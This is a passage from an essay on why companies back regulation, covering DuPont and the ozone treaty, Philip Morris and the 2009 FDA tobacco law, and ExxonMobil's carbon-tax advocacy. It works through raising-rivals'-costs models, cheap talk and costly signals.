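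Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether companies had been hiding finished inventions until a treaty created demand, by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. If they had, applications should have spiked as soon as governments signed the treaty. Instead, the count was flat before 1987 and then climbed gradually. Compared with a group of other industrial chemicals, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400%, or about 135% using a different statistical method, and the difference became clear only in 1989.

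This is good evidence that DuPont had no finished substitute hidden away. It is weaker evidence against Maxwell and Briscoe's main claim, because DuPont could gain from a limit without a finished product if it was more likely than most competitors to develop one. The patents Pielke describes are consistent with that, since a patented process is a long way from a working factory.

But the prospect of profit does not easily explain DuPont's protests. A company eager to open a new market had little reason to fight a 50% cut, unless it wanted the market to open only when its own products were ready. Maxwell and Briscoe think the 1988 announcement sped up a strategy that DuPont had adopted two years earlier, whereas Parson calls it a reaction "in panic" to the panel's report. The chairman's letter of 4 March fits Parson's account better. The new evidence and the threat of tougher American rules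 seem to explain the timing of DuPont's moves, and the prospect of selling substitutes probably made them much easier to accept.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule it also has to obey. Suppose a rule raises one firm's cost per unit by $2 and its rival's by $5, and the market price rises by $4. The first firm earns $2 more on each unit, and its rival earns $1 less. If the first firm sells a million units, it gains $2 million without winning any new customers, while buyers pay $4 more per unit.

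The first firm gains from the rule only if the price rises by more than its own costs do, so a difference in costs between the firms is not enough. If the price rose by only $1.50, the first firm would lose 50 cents a unit and would do better to oppose the rule, even though its rival would lose $3.50.

How far the price rises depends largely on the customers. In Salop and Scheffman's model, one large firm competes with many small ones. If the large firm keeps its output unchanged, their result amounts to this:

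price rise = C ÷ (1 + D ÷ [S × (1 − m)])

Here C is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and m is the large firm's share of the market. D measures how strongly customers respond to price, and S measures how strongly small firms do, so if D is 0.25, a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 0.25%. If the large firm has half the market, D is 0.25 and S is 2, a $5 increase in the small firms' costs raises the price by $5 ÷ 1.25, or $4. If customers can easily buy something else and D is 3, the price rises by only $1.25, and a large firm whose own costs rose by $2 a unit loses 75 cents a unit.

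Refrigerator makers were captive customers. Refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so they would pay several times more for it before they stopped making refrigerators. But many electronics companies, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

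A rule can also impose a fixed cost, which is the same however much a firm produces. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million, that is 10 cents a unit for a firm that sells 100 million units and $10 a unit for a firm that sells 1 million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive to produce, so it helps large firms mainly by driving small ones out or keeping new ones from starting. Critics of AI safety rules object that those rules would have the same effect.

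The Cato Institute's 2003 article *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* presents DuPont's CFC policy as a case of encouraging regulation that raised rivals' costs. That description is only partly right. Developing a substitute took sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, which put it beyond small producers, especially in developing countries. But ICI and the other large producers expected to gain along with DuPont, and they pooled their toxicity tests. The CFC case is closer to one that Salop and Scheffman had described, in which a rule raises every firm's costs equally but can still increase the industry's profits, provided that newcomers cannot enter and customers keep buying.

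### When private and public interests align

In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) studied a range of environmental cases and argued that regulation works best when it gives the regulated companies tangible benefits. In what they call a Stiglerian situation, after George Stigler, the companies gain and the costs are widely spread, so the companies lobby for the rules, which tend to last. In an Olsonian situation, after the economist Mancur Olson, the benefits are spread across the public while a few companies bear the costs and have a strong reason to resist.

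DuPont faced both situations with the same chemicals. The aerosol phase-out was Olsonian, since it spared everyone some ultraviolet light and took sales from a handful of American producers. The treaty was much closer to Stiglerian. It created demand for substitutes that the market would not have created. Few companies could supply them, most customers could afford them, and foreign competitors had to obey the same limits. If any of these conditions had been missing, DuPont would have had less reason to cooperate.

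Stigler would have seen such an arrangement as regulatory capture. Oye and Maxwell see it as an opportunity, and Maxwell and Briscoe later recommended that regulators look for coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Both views can be right about different rules, since the Texas truck limits that favoured the railroads were the same kind of arrangement.

The interests of DuPont and the public diverged again over what should replace CFCs. The two main candidates were HCFCs, which contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not damage it. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, a DuPont witness urged Congress in 1990 to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon do every job. The warning was probably fair for refrigeration, but DuPont also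 had a commercial interest in keeping HCFCs legal.

Governments' positions also followed their companies' products. Falkner describes how DuPont and the French producer Atochem expanded HCFC production, while ICI moved more decisively to HFCs and told the British government that an early switch was feasible. In the 1980s the United States had pressed reluctant Europeans to control CFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments were pressing for a faster end to certain HCFCs, with France as the exception. This could happen without anyone being insincere, because officials on both sides relied on companies to tell them what was technically possible.

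DuPont also changed how it used the science, stressing the uncertainties before 1986 and the risks of delay after it committed to a phase-out. In 1991 it encouraged the EPA to bring forward the CFC deadline, which President Bush moved from 2000 to the end of 1995. The evidence had become much stronger, so some of DuPont's change in emphasis was justified, but an earlier deadline would also have brought customers to the substitutes sooner.

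### The ozone layer, and the trouble with the substitutes

The treaty's results are easier to establish than DuPont's motives. UNEP's *Scientific assessment of ozone layer depletion* (2022) confirms that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. If they keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these projections. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

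The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend, because weather affects it. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

A more important gap in the treaty is that it exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) identifies these emissions as a cause of the delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

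The HFCs that replaced CFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, as Wang Lu of the news agency Xinhua (2026) explains. CFCs are greenhouse gases too, as DuPont acknowledged in its 1986 statement, so the problem existed before the switch. Falkner finds that industry and government officials in North America and Europe largely ignored early warnings that the substitutes, both HCFCs and HFCs, might also need regulation. In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which requires countries to cut HFCs in stages. Carbon News reports that the amendment has 164 ratifications and should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

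Cutting CFCs protected the ozone layer whatever DuPont's managers wanted, but their interests affected when the company acted. It stopped looking for substitutes around 1981, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. If it had continued, the world might have been able to give up CFCs several years earlier. Its interests also influenced which chemicals it promoted, and those choices affected both ozone and the climate.

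Independent scientists had given legislators good reasons to want a limit, so they could accept DuPont's support for one and still question its advice about the pace and the replacements. Congress did roughly this in 1990. It taxed some of the extra revenue that CFC producers stood to earn from scarcity. Over DuPont's objections, it also restricted HCFCs and included an eventual ban on the most widely used one.

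## Philip Morris and the 2009 US tobacco law

Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to regulate cigarettes in June 2009, when it passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, had campaigned for FDA regulation, and several large health charities had also supported the bill. Philip Morris intended to go on selling cigarettes, whereas DuPont could offer substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Philip Morris's main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and Oneindia (2007) reported that some people called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand.

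This looks like an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, except that Philip Morris, the bootlegger, campaigned in public and had once opposed regulation. When the FDA first claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued to stop it. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in March 2000. Soon afterwards, Philip Morris began telling the public that it wanted regulation.

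### What the company's documents show

A 1998 legal settlement with 46 states led to the release of Philip Morris's internal papers. McDaniel and Malone analysed about 3,000 of them in *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) and concluded that the company sought regulation mainly to repair its reputation. In March 2001 its head of corporate affairs, Steve Parrish, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate corporation in the public's eyes. The company's polling that month suggested this could work. When people learned that Philip Morris supported FDA regulation, the share with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50% to 35%.

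The company also supported regulation because it thought some was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. A better image might help with juries, too. When the US Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed.

Before explaining itself to the public, Philip Morris tested possible explanations on 12 focus groups. Participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones, and the company made stability and predictability its main message. That message was self-interested and probably true, but it left out the plan to improve the company's image.

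Philip Morris was less honest about its part in writing the law. In June 2001 Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company did not back a bill by Representative Tom Davis. But McDaniel and Malone found that the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points for Davis and a letter asking colleagues to co-sponsor the bill. The company also publicly called its competitors obstructionists, while one of its lawyers privately told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because then the effort would not look pro-tobacco.

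The evidence that Philip Morris wanted to protect its market share comes mostly from outsiders. Philip Morris had 50.4% of the US cigarette market in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. A market analyst told Oneindia that Reynolds did not want market shares frozen while its Camel brand had only 10%. A Reynolds spokesman, quoted in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, called an earlier version of the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades. Reynolds and Philip Morris had equally strong reasons to disagree about this, but the argument can be checked against the bill's text.

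McDaniel and Malone found only 115 documents from 2003 and none from 2004, so the documents cannot show why the company accepted the terms that became law. Their funders included the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, so there is reason to check their selection of quotations against the documents, which are public.

Readers can use the papers to compare what Philip Morris wanted in 2001 with what it got. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), a critique by opponents of the Act, lists the Act's main provisions.

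| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Required large graphic warnings on both sides |
| Nicotine | No power for the FDA to remove it entirely | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| Safer products | A test based on benefits to individual smokers | A test based on public health |
| State powers | Existing federal limits on state warnings and some lawsuits | Let states restrict advertising, but not set product standards |

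Philip Morris therefore supported a stricter law than the one it had asked for. McDaniel and Malone suspected that when the company endorsed a similar bill in 2004, it already knew the bill would fail. The endorsement would then have made it look responsible without subjecting it to the bill's rules. But the company still supported the bill five years later, when it was about to become law, so it probably wanted the bill to pass.

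### Four provisions: who gained and who lost

The Act put into force the limits on marketing to young people that the FDA had written in 1996, and let the agency add more. The health case was strong, since a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, had found in 2006 that the industry marketed cigarettes to the young. But it would be hard to write a rule that shielded teenagers from cigarette advertising without also protecting Marlboro from competition, because advertising limits favor famous brands. In 2008 Marlboro outsold all of Reynolds's and Lorillard's brands combined, and a small brand that cannot advertise has few other ways to become known. Philip Morris had also wanted to keep sending direct mail to adult smokers, which is most useful to a company that already has millions of customers.

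The Act banned cigarettes in flavours that might attract children, such as strawberry, chocolate and coffee. Few American companies lost much, because the banned flavours were a tiny part of the market. The ban mainly hurt Indonesian makers of clove cigarettes. Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2012 that the United States had discriminated by banning clove while leaving menthol legal.

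Menthol was the commercially important flavour. It cools the throat and makes smoke less harsh, and according to Glantz and colleagues it was in about 70% of the cigarettes that African Americans smoked. The health case for exempting it was weak, but there was a political case, because disputes over menthol had helped to defeat earlier bills. The exemption protected Philip Morris's own menthol brand, but it was worth even more to Lorillard, which made the leading menthol cigarette, Newport, and still opposed the Act. The exemption was therefore a concession to the industry in general, and Congress left the FDA free to ban menthol later.

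The law required a company that wanted to sell a new tobacco product to show the FDA that selling it was "appropriate for the protection of the public health". There was a good reason to ask for proof, because companies had for decades sold "light" cigarettes to people worried about their health, and in 2001 the National Cancer Institute reported that these did not reduce the risks. But the rule hurt competitors who hoped to win customers with new products, and smokers who might have switched to something less harmful. The fixed cost of applying also favoured large companies.

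The Act exempted every product on sale on 15 February 2007 from this review, so Marlboro never had to pass the test that a new and possibly safer product would face. All the established brands gained, and the largest gained most. Some exemption was unavoidable, because no bill that took every cigarette off the shelves could have passed, and a sudden ban would have created a huge black market. These reasons do not explain why the exemption had to be permanent. The FDA could still order changes to existing cigarettes, but it would have to justify each one, while the maker of a new product has to justify selling it at all.

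### Could health campaigners accept this ally?

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association supported the bill. Givel (2005) records that its health advocates said it would "protect kids and save lives". Glantz and colleagues report that these groups thought compromise with the industry was the only way to give the FDA any authority over tobacco.

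The health groups had been wary of Philip Morris. In 2001 they attacked the Davis bill because it barred the FDA from making cigarettes unpalatable. They said this would let companies challenge any change that reduced smoking. When a Philip Morris executive later boasted of having "partnered" with them on the 2004 bill, they wrote to demand that the company stop using the word. However, *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article, cites a report that Paul Billings, a lobbyist for the Lung Association, was cynical at first but later decided that the company's aims had changed.

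Other campaigners thought the company's support was a bad sign. In UCSF's 2005 press release *study shows philip morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image*, Malone urged caution about any FDA bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company". Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians told PR Watch's *Philip Morris/Tobacco-Free Kids FDA Bill Resurfaces* that the bill was "a big gift to Philip Morris". His group had liked the idea until it read all 160 pages. It objected to specific terms, above all the barriers facing less harmful products.

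Philip Morris could benefit from a law that seriously reduced smoking, although some critics argued that it would never support one. Suppose Americans buy 100 packs of cigarettes, Philip Morris sells 50 of them, and it expects new competitors to reduce its sales to 40. A law that cut the market to 90 packs but preserved the company's half would leave it with 45. The company would sell more than it expected to without the law, and public health would improve. Glantz and colleagues say that a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris because it would tend to preserve the existing market. If so, the company might have supported a strong law as readily as a weak one, so its support tells us little about whether this law was strong or weak.

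Philip Morris's threats were more informative, because they showed campaigners which provision the company feared most. When its chief lobbyist learned in 2000 that a draft bill would repeal the federal limits on state warnings and lawsuits, he told Senate staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill with such a provision.

Even a sound law could do harm by making Philip Morris respectable, because distrust of tobacco companies helps to stop people from smoking. The company's own poll found that 63% of people thought FDA regulation would lead the public to believe that cigarettes can be safe. Congress tried to limit this harm by forbidding companies to suggest in their marketing that the FDA had endorsed their products. But it also gave the industry three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee for tobacco, which Glantz and colleagues considered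 indefensible. Weeks before Congress voted, an appeals court had upheld Judge Kessler's ruling that the companies had deliberately deceived the public.

Glantz and colleagues also cited history. The 1965 law that put warnings on cigarette packs stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. After a 1970 compromise, cigarette advertisements left television and radio, along with the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry. Those messages had affected people more than the advertisements had. By contrast, campaigners won smoke-free flights without making a deal. Glantz and colleagues thought the 2008 election had given campaigners another chance to win without one, but that campaigners were still defending terms negotiated when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power.

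Three precedents don't show whether a better bill would have passed in 2009, and waiting for one risked deaths that the Act might have prevented. Suppose the Act prevented 1% of the roughly 440,000 deaths that tobacco then caused each year, and a law twice as effective would have taken four more years to pass. The better law would have prevented as many deaths in total after eight years, and more from then on. But if it had only an even chance of ever passing, its expected benefit would never have caught up. Both camps could accept this arithmetic, but they disagreed about the chance of getting a better law and about whether a weak one would make it harder to pass a strong one later.

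### What followed

Smoking was already falling before the 2009 Act, and it has fallen a long way since. In Gallup's polls, between 40% and 45% of American adults smoked from 1945 until the early 1970s, and only 20% did by 2012. In the US government's survey of high school students, the proportion who smoked fell by about 5% a year both before and after the Act, from 36.4% in 1997 to 19.5% in 2009 and 15.7% in 2013.

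If the comparison starts in 2003 instead, when 21.9% of students smoked, the decline before the Act was only about 2% a year, which makes the Act look more effective. But the federal tax on a pack of cigarettes also rose by 62 cents in April 2009, two months before Congress passed the Act. Student smoking fell fastest from 2013 to 2021, by about 16% a year, to only 3.8% in 2021. Many teenagers took up vaping in those years, and the legal age for buying tobacco rose to 21. The Act may have contributed to the decline, but these figures cannot show by how much.

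Philip Morris kept its lead in cigarettes, though its share of the market fell from about half in 2008 to roughly 46% in 2024. Competitors who had feared that the law would freeze market shares were nearly right about the outcome, but the law may not have caused it, since Marlboro had dominated for decades before it passed. The law did not protect Philip Morris from e-cigarettes, which the FDA began to regulate only in 2016, after they had been on sale for years. In 2018 its parent company, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for a 35% stake in the e-cigarette maker Juul, and it later lost almost all of that money.

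Altria now sells vapes and nicotine pouches, and it has turned against the review of new products. It sued the FDA on 2 September to force an overhaul (Rumney and Stempel, *Altria sues FDA over tobacco product review system*, 2026). Its subsidiaries complain that the Act gives the agency 180 days to decide on an application but that it routinely takes far longer (Reason, *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules*, 2026). Reynolds, which had warned about these barriers in 2009, wants its own subsidiaries to join the case (Law360, *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*).

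Altria's change of position fits its change of products, but its complaint may still be right. Anyone can compare the dates of the FDA's decisions with the deadline in the Act. Reason also argues that vapes and pouches are far less hazardous than cigarettes yet face requirements that cigarettes do not. Nitzkin had pointed out this flaw before the Act passed.

The FDA had already begun to relax its rules. In May 2026 it authorised four flavoured e-cigarettes, two of them in flavours other than tobacco or menthol. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026) criticised the decision. According to an FDA memo cited in ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), the fruit-flavoured products were not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones. The agency also issued guidance that lets companies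 launch some products before it has fully reviewed them. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some of the officials responsible for enforcement learned of the guidance only the night before. Paediatricians, health groups and parents sued over it in July.

Tahir (2026), in *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations*, found that tobacco interests gave $6 million in 2025 to Donald Trump's inauguration and a group that supports him. A week before the guidance appeared, Reynolds gave the group another $5 million. The administration also cut staff who worked on anti-tobacco policy. The donations give the public a reason to ask why the FDA bypassed its own experts and the usual period for public comment, but they do not prove that the industry bought the guidance, nor do they make vapes more dangerous.

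Courts have pushed the agency in the same direction. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusals of more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products, ruling that the agency had in effect made a new rule without the required public consultation (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). On 28 September the FDA announced that it intended to replace its framework for reviewing new products (FDA, 2026), though it must still apply the Act's public-health test.

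Two of the Act's main promises to health campaigners remain unfulfilled. Cigarette packs still do not carry the graphic warnings, and in August 2026 an appeals court upheld another delay (Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*). Menthol cigarettes are still legal and make up more than a third of US sales. In 2022 the FDA proposed banning them, and research suggested a ban could prevent 650,000 early deaths over four decades.

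The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that the agency received 175,000 comments on the proposed menthol ban, 97% of them form letters opposing it. Nearly half of those letters used the same language as campaigns run by Altria or Reynolds. The Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely in April 2024, citing the huge public response, and the Trump administration dropped it in 2025. The letters were probably not the only reason for the postponement, because Biden was seeking re-election and needed the votes of Black Americans, and about 80% of Black smokers use menthols. Some civil rights and police groups, including some that had received tobacco money, had warned that a ban would lead to illicit sales and biased policing. Canada and the European Union banned menthol earlier, and researchers have found neither problem there.

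### Which suspicions were useful

The Act gave the FDA new powers, including the power to order less nicotine in every cigarette, and these had value despite Philip Morris's bad motives. Those motives were more useful for deciding which clauses to examine. Anyone who asked what a company with half the market would gain from the bill would have looked closely at the review of new products and the exemption for old ones, which together have made it easier to keep selling cigarettes than to introduce a less harmful alternative.

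Someone looking only at Philip Morris would have missed other weaknesses in the bill. The menthol exemption helped a competitor that opposed the bill more than it helped Philip Morris. Glantz and colleagues noticed that the FDA would have to consider whether a new rule might create demand for contraband, and the menthol campaign later relied on fears of illicit sales. They also predicted years of lawsuits against any rule the industry disliked, and the industry has repeatedly fought the FDA in court. But they counted the graphic warnings as a clear step forward, and smokers still haven't seen them.

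Congress could have kept the FDA's new powers and either set a deadline for reviewing cigarettes already on the market or created an easier route for products shown to be much less harmful than smoking. Philip Morris might have withdrawn its support over the deadline, since Marlboro had the most to lose. It would have had less reason to object to the easier route, which its parent company is now seeking in court.

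## ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

Philip Morris may have endorsed a tobacco bill in 2004 because it expected the bill to fail. In 2021 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil seemed to describe the same tactic on video. The company had publicly favoured a carbon tax for twelve years, but he called the tax a talking point that would never become law.

A carbon tax charges companies for each ton of carbon dioxide that they or their fuels emit. ExxonMobil dates its support to a January 2009 speech in Washington by its chief executive, Rex Tillerson. Tillerson (2009), in *Exxon Mobil CEO Advocates Carbon Tax*, called the tax "a more direct, a more transparent and a more effective approach" than cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. He wanted the tax to be revenue neutral, meaning the government would cut other taxes by as much as the new one raised.

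The timing gave people a reason to doubt Tillerson. The incoming Obama administration wanted cap-and-trade, and a cap-and-trade bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 by 219 votes to 212. MasterResource, a free-market blog, interpreted the speech as support for a carbon tax as the lesser evil, which let ExxonMobil fight hard against cap-and-trade. The bill died in the Senate, and in 2013 Tillerson told an audience in Cleveland that he would not support a carbon tax "today".

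The company could also gain from the tax itself. It sells a lot of natural gas, which emits less carbon than coal, so a tax would bring it customers who now burn coal. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, makes this point in Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Support of a Tax on Carbon*. But ExxonMobil also sells petrol, and MasterResource estimates that a tax of $50 a ton would add about 45 cents to the price of a gallon. Whether the company would profit overall therefore depended on the rate and on which other climate rules the tax replaced.

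In 2017 ExxonMobil became a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, a group of companies, economists and charities. Sobczyk (2021), in *Exxon suspended from climate group after sting tape*, describes the group's plan as a carbon fee that starts at $40 a ton, with the revenue returned to the public as a dividend. By MasterResource's figures, the fee would add about 36 cents to a gallon of petrol. ExxonMobil gave the group $1 million in 2018.

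### The undercover recording

In May 2021, reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative journalism unit, posed as recruitment consultants who wanted to hire a Washington lobbyist for a client. They approached Keith McCoy, a senior director in ExxonMobil's Washington office, and secretly recorded a Zoom call with him. Unearthed published his remarks at the end of June in *Inside Exxon's playbook*, and the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed the video.

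McCoy said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, and that "the cynical side of me says, yeah, we kind of know that". But he said the tax gave ExxonMobil an answer when people asked what the company supported, and he considered it "an effective advocacy tool". When the reporter asked whether the company had calculated that the tax would never happen, McCoy agreed that it would not. He also said the company had joined "shadow groups" to work against early climate efforts and was lobbying to shrink President Biden's infrastructure bill.

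Greenpeace campaigns against oil companies, so it was an interested party too, and it chose which clips to release. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked for the full, unedited video so that people could judge the remarks in context. The request was reasonable, because at least one other remark suggested that the company's support for a carbon tax was sincere. According to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021), McCoy also said that if lawmakers put forward a bill, the company would show them its support. He also had a reason to sound shrewd, since he thought he was talking to people who recruited lobbyists.

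McCoy apologised for his comments but complained that Greenpeace had deceived him, so the argument was about whether the comments were true. ExxonMobil said that he had played no part in developing its policy positions. It also said that Unearthed had misdescribed its work on the infrastructure bill, which it said concerned taxes that could put American businesses at a disadvantage. Darren Woods, Tillerson's successor as chief executive, called the comments "disturbing and inaccurate" in *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing* and wrote that a price on carbon was essential to reaching net zero emissions. He added that the company was discussing other options because the tax had met some resistance.

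The Climate Leadership Council at first defended ExxonMobil, saying that it had helped bring other organisations on board. After an internal review, the Council suspended the company on 6 August. ExxonMobil called the decision "disappointing and counterproductive" and promised to keep advocating a carbon price. Nair and Shaw report in *Exxon Suspended from Climate Advocacy Group It Helped Form* that the company stayed in another group, the Alliance for Market Solutions. The Alliance's director said that ExxonMobil had always treated a carbon tax as essential to long-term climate policy, but ExxonMobil helps fund the Alliance.

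### Was the tax good, and did ExxonMobil want it?

The economic case for a carbon tax is that it cuts emissions where doing so costs least. Suppose one factory can avoid two tons of emissions for $20 each, and another would have to spend $100 to avoid a single ton. A rule that made each factory cut one ton would cost them $120 in total. Under a tax of $40 a ton, the first factory would cut both tons because that costs less than paying the tax, and the second would pay the tax instead. Emissions would fall by the same two tons, but the cuts would cost only $40. *If It's Good Enough for Big Oil…* reports that economists of the left and the right agree that taxing carbon is the most efficient way to cut emissions.

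The tax faces serious objections. It sets a price without limiting total emissions, so a government that guesses the wrong rate will miss its target. Poorer households spend more of their income on energy, although an equal dividend for everyone could more than repay many of them. ConocoPhillips, another oil company in the Council, says in *Carbon Pricing* that the tax should bring some relief from other climate laws. If a $40 tax replaced rules that would have cut emissions more, the climate would be worse off.

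McCoy's remarks are not evidence about what factories would do at $40 a ton, or about how much a dividend would help the poor. His prediction that the tax would not pass might matter to campaigners deciding where to spend their time, but a policy can be good and still lack the votes. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group that also belonged to the Council, judged the company and the policy separately. Its *WRI Statement on CLC Separation from Exxon* (2021) welcomed ExxonMobil's separation from the Council and repeated that a carbon price was a key part of a fair and efficient climate policy.

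The recording is evidence that ExxonMobil didn't want the tax, but weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. News reports said that ExxonMobil backed the tax only because it would never pass, but the words Unearthed published don't go quite that far. Someone can think a policy has no chance, find it useful to be known as a supporter, and still want it, as many people who vote for small parties do.

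Observers had disagreed about ExxonMobil's sincerity for years. The Tax Policy Center's *Exxon, Yes Exxon, Backs a Carbon Tax* suggested that the company probably meant what it said, because one federal tax would be better for it than a patchwork of state rules. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had introduced a carbon tax bill, thought the company's support might be a deliberate deception, according to the Carbon Tax Center (2016).

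In 2015, Greg Dotson of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asked whether ExxonMobil wanted a carbon tax or only thought it the best of several bad options. Perhaps the company would have liked no climate policy best, a carbon tax next, and cap-and-trade or detailed regulation least. A company with those preferences would praise the tax when a worse policy seemed likely and lose interest when the threat passed, which is roughly what ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, did between 2009 and 2013. It could sincerely say that a carbon tax is better than cap-and-trade, but saying "we support a carbon tax" would mislead listeners into thinking it wanted Congress to pass one.

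### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that a listener can learn from cheap talk, but learns less the further the speaker's interests are from the listener's.

Suppose the best carbon tax could be anything from $0 to $100 a ton, with every figure equally likely. An oil company knows the right figure and legislators do not, but the company always wants a tax $10 below it. If legislators believed whatever number the company gave, it would name one that was $10 too low. If they added $10 to correct for this, it would name an even lower one. So legislators can't rely on the company for an exact number, but they can rely on it to say whether the best tax is above or below $70. If it says "above", they choose the middle of that range, $85, and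 if it says "below", they choose $35. When the best tax is $80, the company wants $70, which is closer to $85 than to $35, so it has no reason to lie. When the best tax is $60, it wants $50, which is closer to $35, so it again has no reason to lie. But if the company wanted a tax $25 or more below the best one, legislators could learn nothing from what it said.

In that example, the company's words at least affect the tax, but ExxonMobil had good reason to think that its own would not. Fred Upton, a senior House Republican, recalled in 2012 that he had told its officials that carbon taxes were going nowhere in Congress. A company can safely praise a tax that has no chance of passing, whether it wants the tax or dreads it, so the praise does not show which is true.

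A *costly signal* is an act that is evidence about the actor because it would be too expensive for someone insincere. Its cost has to be large compared with what an insincere company would gain by pretending. Suppose that appearing to support the tax is worth $5 million in goodwill to any oil company. Giving $1 million to a campaign would then be worthwhile whether or not the company was sincere. Giving $20 million would make sense only for a company that valued the gift's effect on the tax at $15 million or more, so it would be good evidence that the company wanted the tax.

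### How much a company's support says about a policy

Legislators can discount a company's support for a policy much as they would the testimony of a witness with a stake in the case. Suppose 100 of 200 proposals are good and the other 100 are bad. A company that would profit from all of them might back 90 of the good ones and 80 of the bad ones. Its support would then raise the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to only about 53% (90 of 170).

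Now suppose that all 200 proposals would cost the company money. It might back 30 of the good ones, because its managers care about the result or fear something worse, and only 5 of the bad ones. Then 30 of the 35 proposals it backs, or about 86%, are good.

Support would count against a policy only if ExxonMobil backed bad proposals more often than good ones, for instance because it profited from a loophole. If it backed 80 out of 100 bad proposals and 50 out of 100 good ones, a proposal with its support would have only a 38% chance of being good. A critic who claims this has to identify the loophole that ExxonMobil would profit from.

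Opposition from those who would pay is also weak evidence. The company that backs 35 of the costly proposals refuses the other 165, and 70 of those are good. Its refusal therefore lowers the chance that a proposal is good only slightly, from 50% to about 42%. Likewise, coal companies' attacks on a carbon tax are only weak evidence against it.

ExxonMobil's support is closer to the first case than the second. A carbon tax might have cost it money, but Congress was not going to pass one, so the company risked very little by supporting it. An undecided legislator would learn more from economists with no stake in the tax.

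### Testing whether a company means it

A company's conduct gives some evidence of whether it wants what it asks for, whether or not it owes the public sincerity. The evidence includes the money it spends, the votes it seeks, the allies it funds, the costs it accepts early and what it does when a law is about to pass. These tests work as well for an AI company as for an oil company, though a company can fake each of them to some degree.

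ExxonMobil's $1 million gift to the Council paid for advocacy of a specific plan, but it equaled less than 1% of what the company spent on federal lobbying from 2011 to 2021. The House Oversight Committee's *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021), by the committee's Democratic staff, puts that spending at more than $119 million. A company could also spend a great deal with little commitment to a tax, for instance on advertisements that praise the idea without naming a rate or a bill.

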